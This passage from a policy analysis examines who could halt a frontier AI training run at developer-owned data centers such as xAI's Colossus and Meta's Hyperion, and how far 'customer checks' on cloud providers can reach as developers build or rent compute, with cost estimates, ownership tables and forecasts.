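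Blue Owl's funds own most of the Hyperion venture, but Meta has the right to use the campus while its leases last. Meta's announced terms do not cover which models it may train there. Blue Owl could have asked for a right to end the lease if Meta ignored a serious safety warning. But using that right would have meant losing the campus's only tenant, so its investors had good reason not to ask for it.

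Lenders have more influence before they make a loan. Loan agreements for large projects often contain environmental conditions, and a bank could similarly require an outside audit of large training runs. If the borrower broke that condition, the bank might be able to demand early repayment. No lender to xAI or Meta is known to have asked for such a condition or used a loan to halt a run.

xAI looks more exposed to this kind of pressure, since it has had to borrow at high interest rates. Meta can pay for much more of its construction itself. Its revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the San Antonio television station KSAT. A lender that refused Meta would probably affect the price or timing of its next campus more than the work at its existing ones.

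### Why shareholders have little power

Shareholders can vote against a company's managers for almost any reason, including fear of its AI. They could elect directors who promised to suspend training. But they normally vote only once a year, and many of their proposals are only advisory. At both SpaceX and Meta, a founder also controls most of the votes.

Zuckerberg has recently held about 61 percent of Meta's votes with roughly an eighth of its stock, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can therefore win a shareholder vote even if every other shareholder opposes him. By one analysis, about 68 percent of outside shareholders' votes in 2019 supported a proposal to replace him as chairman, but the proposal failed.

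Meta now plans to issue nonvoting shares, called Class C, from January 2027. If a founder holds 61 of a company's 100 votes and the company sells shares carrying 20 new votes, his portion falls to about 51 percent. If the new shares carry no votes, he keeps 61 percent however many the company sells.

The new shares will also let Zuckerberg sell stock without giving up votes, because existing shareholders will receive one nonvoting Class C share for each share they own. Meta warned that his voting power could fall to about 53 percent or lower if he had to sell shares to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race*. At 53 percent, he could still outvote all other shareholders combined.

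Before SpaceX took over xAI and listed its shares, Musk held about 42 percent of SpaceX's stock and about 79 percent of its votes. Those transactions will have changed the figures, but there is no sign that he has lost control. Other investors can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, which might make expansion more expensive. They cannot replace Musk without his consent while he keeps a majority of the votes.

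### Emergency and market-access powers

No American law clearly authorizes the president to halt a domestic training run because a model seems dangerous. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to collect reports, also lets a president put defense orders first and direct scarce materials toward national defense. In theory, an administration could use it to send Nvidia's next chips to another buyer, but using it to switch off a cluster would stretch the law much further. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not given him that power.

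The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would also be a poor fit. It lets a president respond to a threat from abroad by blocking transactions that involve a foreign interest. An American company training a model on its own machines in Tennessee may involve neither a foreign threat nor a foreign interest.

Recent emergency orders in the electricity industry have been meant to keep power stations running. In November, Michigan's attorney general said she would challenge a seventh federal order requiring a coal plant to stay open past its planned retirement (Dorsey, 2026, *Mich. AG To Fight 7th DOE Order Keeping Coal Plant Open*). She argued that the Energy Department was ignoring an appeals court decision against an earlier order. The government's support for xAI in the turbine case also suggests that the current administration is unlikely to cut off power to Colossus.

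The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model's access to the EU market, and may do so explicitly for safety reasons. It does not appear to have used this power against Meta or xAI. If it did, the developer would lose European customers but could continue training in the United States and use the model internally.

| Who could act | Trigger | Likely speed | Could act because a model is dangerous? | Has it halted a frontier run for that reason? |
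|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, against a tenant | Notice or breach of contract | 90 days at Colossus; possibly days elsewhere | Yes, if the contract allows it | No known case |
| Chip seller | Its own decision | Affects only future chips | Generally yes | No known case |
| Utility | Nonpayment or a grid emergency | Minutes to weeks | Generally no | No known case |
| Utility commission | An application for new plants or rates | Months; new plants take years | Generally no | No known case |
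| Air-permit authority or court | A breach of pollution law | Months or years | No | No known case |
| Landlord, chip owner or lender | Default or breach of contract | Weeks to months | Only if the contract allows it | No known case |
| Shareholders | A vote | Up to a year | Yes, but the founders can outvote them | No known case |
| US president | An emergency that fits an existing law | Possibly days | Doubtful | No known case |
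| European Commission | A breach of the AI Act | Unclear | Yes, but only over the EU market | No known case |

### The case against policing AI through permits

If Mississippi refused the turbines because of concerns about Grok, or Louisiana refused Meta's gas plants because of Muse, the results would be arbitrary. A developer that gets all its power from the grid needs no permit for gas turbines, so the same model might be blocked at one site but not at another. The officials involved know about smog and electricity bills, and have no particular ability to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If they refused a permit application that met every written requirement, a court would probably overturn the decision.

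Governments could also abuse such a power. In the turbine case, the Justice Department claimed that it could end a private group's lawsuit even if the group and the court objected. The NAACP's lawyers warned that this would let any White House protect a favored polluter, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. The lawyers represent one side, but their concern is reasonable. An administration that could use permits to police AI might also approve a friendly company's power plant and delay a rival's, citing safety both times.

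The Louisiana dispute raises a similar concern at the state level. A utility executive helped write motions for the commission that regulates his company. Companies would have even more reason to seek that kind of influence if commissioners could also decide which AI models went ahead.

Despite this objection, AI developers still have to follow ordinary rules. If Brown orders the turbines off, she will be enforcing the Clean Air Act, and any interruption to Grok will be a side effect, as lost production would be at a factory. Regulators can also ask about AI when the answer matters to their own work. Louisiana's commissioners had good reason to ask how much electricity Meta would need, because other customers might have to pay for plants that Meta stopped using.

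To halt a run because the model is dangerous, a government would need a law that sets out who can give the order, what evidence they need and how the company can appeal. Musk's promise to take machines back from an AI that harms humanity includes none of those protections. SpaceX doesn't need them to end a private contract, but its tenants have to trust Musk's judgment of what counts as harm.

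## How common will developers with their own data centers become?

More frontier developers will probably train on machines they run themselves, but fewer will keep all those machines for their own models. Anthropic has rented nearly all its computing so far but has now committed about $161 billion to leasing chips directly. SpaceX, by contrast, now rents out much of the Colossus site to xAI's rivals. Of the seven leading American developers, only Meta runs large clusters without renting any of them out, and it also rents a great deal of computing from others.

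Anthropic's leases could put some of its training outside the scope of a customer check, but the check can now cover chips that were once used only for Grok, because SpaceX rents them out.

### Who builds and who rents in late 2026

Google, Microsoft and Amazon build data centers, develop models and rent out machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes them as almost certainly the three largest AI clouds. Google also rents chips from SpaceX, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its customers.

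OpenAI owns less of its computing capacity than its Stargate project might suggest. Stargate is a $500 billion building plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from a small tracker of signed contracts, attributes all of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in AI computing contracts to OpenAI's Stargate deal. Oracle is therefore the provider under that deal, so a customer check would cover OpenAI's work there. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relied on leaked accounts.

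Anthropic rents from more companies than OpenAI does. Besides its SpaceX contracts, it agreed in August to spend $45 billion at Nscale's campus in West Virginia. In October it was discussing a second building there with 460 megawatts of computing power, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026). It has also signed a seven-year, $11.6 billion contract with Akamai (The Business Times' *Anthropic signs US$11.6 billion cloud deal with Akamai*). Business Standard reports that Akamai will supply general-purpose processors, starting in the second half of 2027. These are far too slow to train a frontier model, so a customer check could reasonably exclude them.

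Anthropic is also preparing to run more of its own computing. It announced a $50 billion plan to build sites in Texas and New York with the neocloud Fluidstack, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*. Its leases of equipment from the chip designer Broadcom were larger, at $161.2 billion, or 31 percent of the $518 billion total, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on the confidential prospectus. In a later prospectus, Anthropic raised its total commitments to $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

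Under the new approach, which Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, partners will provide the land, power and data center operations, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. A customer check could apply to this computing capacity only if the partners' "operations" include running the machines as well as the power and cooling.

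Meta builds its own data centers and also rents computing capacity. Its contracts with CoreWeave now total $35 billion, according to Verdict's *Meta partners with CoreWeave in $21bn AI cloud expansion*. Its contract with Nebius covers $12 billion for dedicated capacity and up to $15 billion for any further capacity available, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs $27 billion cloud deal with Nebius*.

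There is less evidence about developers outside the United States. The French developer Mistral announced in June 2025 that it would build a data center and offer computing to customers under the name Mistral Compute. In China, Alibaba develops the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business. DeepSeek, also in China, said in 2024 that it had built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It is not known to rent machines to others, so it may now be closer than Meta or xAI to the old picture of a developer with its own chips and no tenants.

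| Developer | Builds its own sites | Rents from others | Rents to others | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes, from SpaceX | Yes | Epoch AI; Infobae for SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, from neoclouds | Yes | Epoch AI |
| Amazon | Yes | No known case | Yes | Epoch AI |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, from CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and others | Talks, but no known contract | Epoch AI; Verdict; The Decoder; Stan; Constantin for the talks |
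| xAI | Yes | Leases some chips from Valor | Yes, through SpaceX | Epoch AI; Roytburg for Valor; Infobae for the tenants |
| OpenAI | Partly, through Stargate | Yes, for most of its computing | No known case | CNA; AIStockWire; Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | Starting to, with partners | Yes, for most of its computing | No known case | UA.News; CNA; The Korea Times |
| Mistral | Announced in 2025 | Probably, from Fluidstack | Announced in 2025 | Mistral's announcement; Liberal.gr |
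| Alibaba | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Alibaba's descriptions of its cloud business |
| DeepSeek | Yes, as of 2024 | Unclear | No known case | DeepSeek's 2024 description of its cluster |

### What the ownership figures count

Large technology companies own a growing share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 percent in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google had about 25 percent, and Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and anything Chinese companies rent abroad.

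These figures count chips by who owns them, not who uses them. When Anthropic trains on a Google chip, Epoch AI counts the chip as Google's. The rise from 63 to 71 percent doesn't show that developers are moving to in-house compute. Some of it comes from cloud companies buying chips to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, and a customer check could cover those rentals. Epoch AI also doesn't go by strict legal ownership, so it may credit a technology company with chips that outside investors partly own.

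In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues studied individual large clusters and found that companies' share of total computing power rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. But the study classifies both a CoreWeave cluster for rent and a Meta cluster that only Meta uses as private, so these figures don't show whether the companies rent their machines out.

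### How much of the frontier could a customer check reach?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is more useful here because it estimates the chip fleets that five leading developers actually use. It expresses each fleet as the number of H100s that would match its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Developer | H100 equivalents used, December 2025 | 90 percent confidence interval | Main source of computing |
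|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | In-house |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | In-house |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | In-house |

OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 48 percent of these developers' computing at the end of 2025, so a customer check could have covered roughly half of it. Combining the extremes of all five intervals gives a plausible range of 30 to 64 percent for that share. The estimate leaves out Meta's rentals, which were only beginning.

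The reachable share has probably grown since then. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 275,000 H100s, and moving that much from xAI to Anthropic would raise the share from 48 to 52 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also projected that the two big renters would roughly quadruple their computing power in 2026 while the world's total tripled. If Google, Meta and xAI also tripled theirs, the reachable share would be 55 percent by the end of the year.

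Spending figures support part of that forecast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

None of these datasets isolates frontier training. Epoch AI's usage figures combine research, training and serving, and the mix differs between developers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and the other half for research and development, which includes training. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. A developer with both kinds of machines can also choose where to train, as Meta did with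 Muse Wonder.

### Is it cheaper to build?

Running one's own chips looks cheaper than renting them if they stay useful for at least three years. 22V Research (2026), an investment analyst, puts recent rentals of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems at about $16 million per megawatt a year. A powered shell, a building with electricity but no chips, costs about $2 million.

The tenant of a shell still has to supply the computers. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 cost about $38 million per megawatt, and computing equipment typically makes up 70 percent of such a cost, or $26.6 million. Anthropic might finance that at 9 percent interest, the standard rate on notes it can issue to Broadcom. Over five years, the payments would come to about $6.8 million a year per megawatt. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) gives a Tennessee electricity price of six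 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would add roughly $0.7 million a year. The total, including the shell, would be $9.6 million a year, 40 percent less than renting.

The saving shrinks quickly if the chips need replacing sooner. The annual cost would rise to about $13.2 million if Anthropic had to replace them after three years, and to $17.9 million, more than the rent, if it had to do so after two. An interest rate of 13 percent instead of 9 over five years would add only $0.7 million a year. These estimates omit staff and repairs, and Vera Rubin systems probably cost more than the older chips at Colossus 2. But xAI's first H100s have been running since 2024 and still earn rent, which suggests two years is too pessimistic.

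However, few developers can raise the money to build at this scale. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and told investors it expected about 30 by 2030, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. At $38 million per megawatt, the additional capacity would cost about $1.07 trillion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, so other companies will have to own most of that capacity. Even Meta spent more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 ($34.9 billion) than its operations brought in ($32.8 billion in cash), according to the company.

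Lenders have also become more cautious. The Korea Times reported that CoreWeave's shares fell sharply in October over its $50 billion of debt. Musk then claimed that lenders had almost completely cut off companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers, and predicted that many of the sector's 200-odd firms would fail (Infobae). He had reason to exaggerate, because SpaceX has such income and competes with these firms.

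Anthropic's latest lease shows that lenders now want a guarantee for part of the debt. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new $63 billion company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with Broadcom as the guarantor. If, for example, Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $14 billion to bring their recovery to 72.5 percent of the debt. The lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

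This caution pushes weaker developers toward renting, but it also hurts the neoclouds they might rent from. If many neoclouds fail, developers will rent from fewer and larger companies. Regulators would then have fewer providers to supervise, but a larger share of those providers would compete with their own customers.

Other pressures favor building. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, investors and rivals, and that they could restrict its access to computing or raise the price. It wants to depend on them less. Chips are also scarce. Anthropic told investors that demand for its models consistently exceeds the computing it has, and it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A direct lease lets it reserve chips without waiting for a cloud company to order them. Secrecy may be a lesser reason.

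### Why do owners become providers?

A developer that owns chips gains by renting them out when the rent exceeds what the chips would earn running its own models. Anthropic made $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, so it would need a very high rent to give up its chips. A developer with fewer paying users could gain from renting out its chips at a lower price.

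SpaceX also charges unusually high rents. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Anthropic originally agreed to pay three times as much per megawatt as other providers charged, and Google four times as much. Google's 110,000 chips probably need about 240 megawatts, so Google pays roughly $46 million per megawatt a year, nearly three times the recent price for Vera Rubin systems.

The premium on the original Anthropic contract depends on how many chips it covered. Alderson counted only the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, which gives $50 million per megawatt. If the contract covered 325,000 chips at both sites, the chips would need about 560 megawatts, and Anthropic would have paid about $27 million per megawatt. Part of the premium in both contracts pays for the short notice period, since neoclouds usually need commitments of several years to satisfy their lenders.

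Alderson calculated that the two original contracts would repay the roughly $40 billion cost of both Colossus sites in about 18 months, not counting running costs or the chips' depreciation. The tenants could leave before then, but a developer with idle chips would still find such contracts hard to turn down.

#### Was Grok the reason?

Weak demand for Grok is probably why SpaceX had so many chips available in May 2026. Alderson thought xAI had overestimated how much computing Grok would need, though he also gave some weight to the general shortage and to SpaceX's wish to impress investors before listing its shares.

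SpaceX now appears to build data centers partly for tenants, not only for Grok. It kept expanding Colossus 2 and more than doubled the value of Anthropic's contract. If it had merely bought too many chips, it would have had little reason to order hundreds of thousands more.

A developer that owns data centers and has a strong model may still rent out machines, as Google does. About half of Google's computing for AI goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and also runs Gemini for companies. But Google had a cloud business long before the current shortage, so its example is weak evidence that other developers will start one.

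Meta is the better test. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) interpreted Meta's cloud plan as a sign that too few people were using its models. Ontiveros and colleagues pointed out that Meta was still signing contracts for more capacity, and argued that the option to rent it out makes buying chips less risky. Both explanations could be true. Meta might buy more capacity than its models need because it expects to rent out the rest.

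Meta may not find many customers. In *Meta's cloud compute dreams* (Gioino, 2026), Mark Douglas, who runs an advertising company, said that few companies can use raw data center capacity and predicted that Meta's plan would be temporary. AIStockWire's count supports his point about customers, since OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89 percent of the value of all signed contracts. If Anthropic leases enough chips of its own, SpaceX could lose its largest tenant and use those machines for Grok again.

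The pattern therefore seems to hold in general for owners whose models earn less than the going rent. It would weaken if chips became plentiful or if the owners' models became more popular.

### Three forecasts

**If chips stay scarce, Meta will probably rent machines to another company by the end of 2027.** This forecast will be wrong if, by then, Meta has signed no such contract and the hourly price of renting AI chips is still at or above its late-2026 level. The $10 billion, two-year lease that Meta discussed with Anthropic would cover about 110 megawatts at the price Google pays SpaceX, or about 310 megawatts at the recent Vera Rubin price. That capacity equals roughly 120,000 to 350,000 H100s, at the power and speed assumed for Colossus 2's chips. The lease would raise the share of frontier computing that customer checks could reach from 55 percent to at most 57 percent. The checks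 would still not cover Muse training on Meta's own campuses.

**If Broadcom's equipment arrives on schedule from 2027 and Anthropic runs it, Anthropic will probably train a frontier model on in-house compute by the end of 2028.** The forecast would be wrong if Anthropic's disclosures showed that outside providers still ran the machines for all its largest training runs. Anthropic's move to in-house compute could matter more than anything Meta does. If half of Anthropic's projected fleet moved beyond the reach of customer checks, the share of the five developers' computing that the checks cover would fall from 55 to 44 percent. The share of training they cover could fall further, since Anthropic might train on its own chips and serve users from rented ones.

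**If lenders keep demanding guarantees or other income, probably no new developer will train its first model above 10²⁶ operations on its own cluster before 2029.** A new developer is one not listed in the table of builders and renters above. A 100-megawatt site could complete such a run in about a month but would cost roughly $3.8 billion to build. Renting the same capacity for a month would cost about $130 million at the recent Vera Rubin price, though a provider might insist on a longer contract. If that forecast holds, a customer check could cover nearly every new developer's first frontier run, provided the developer rented in a country that required the check.
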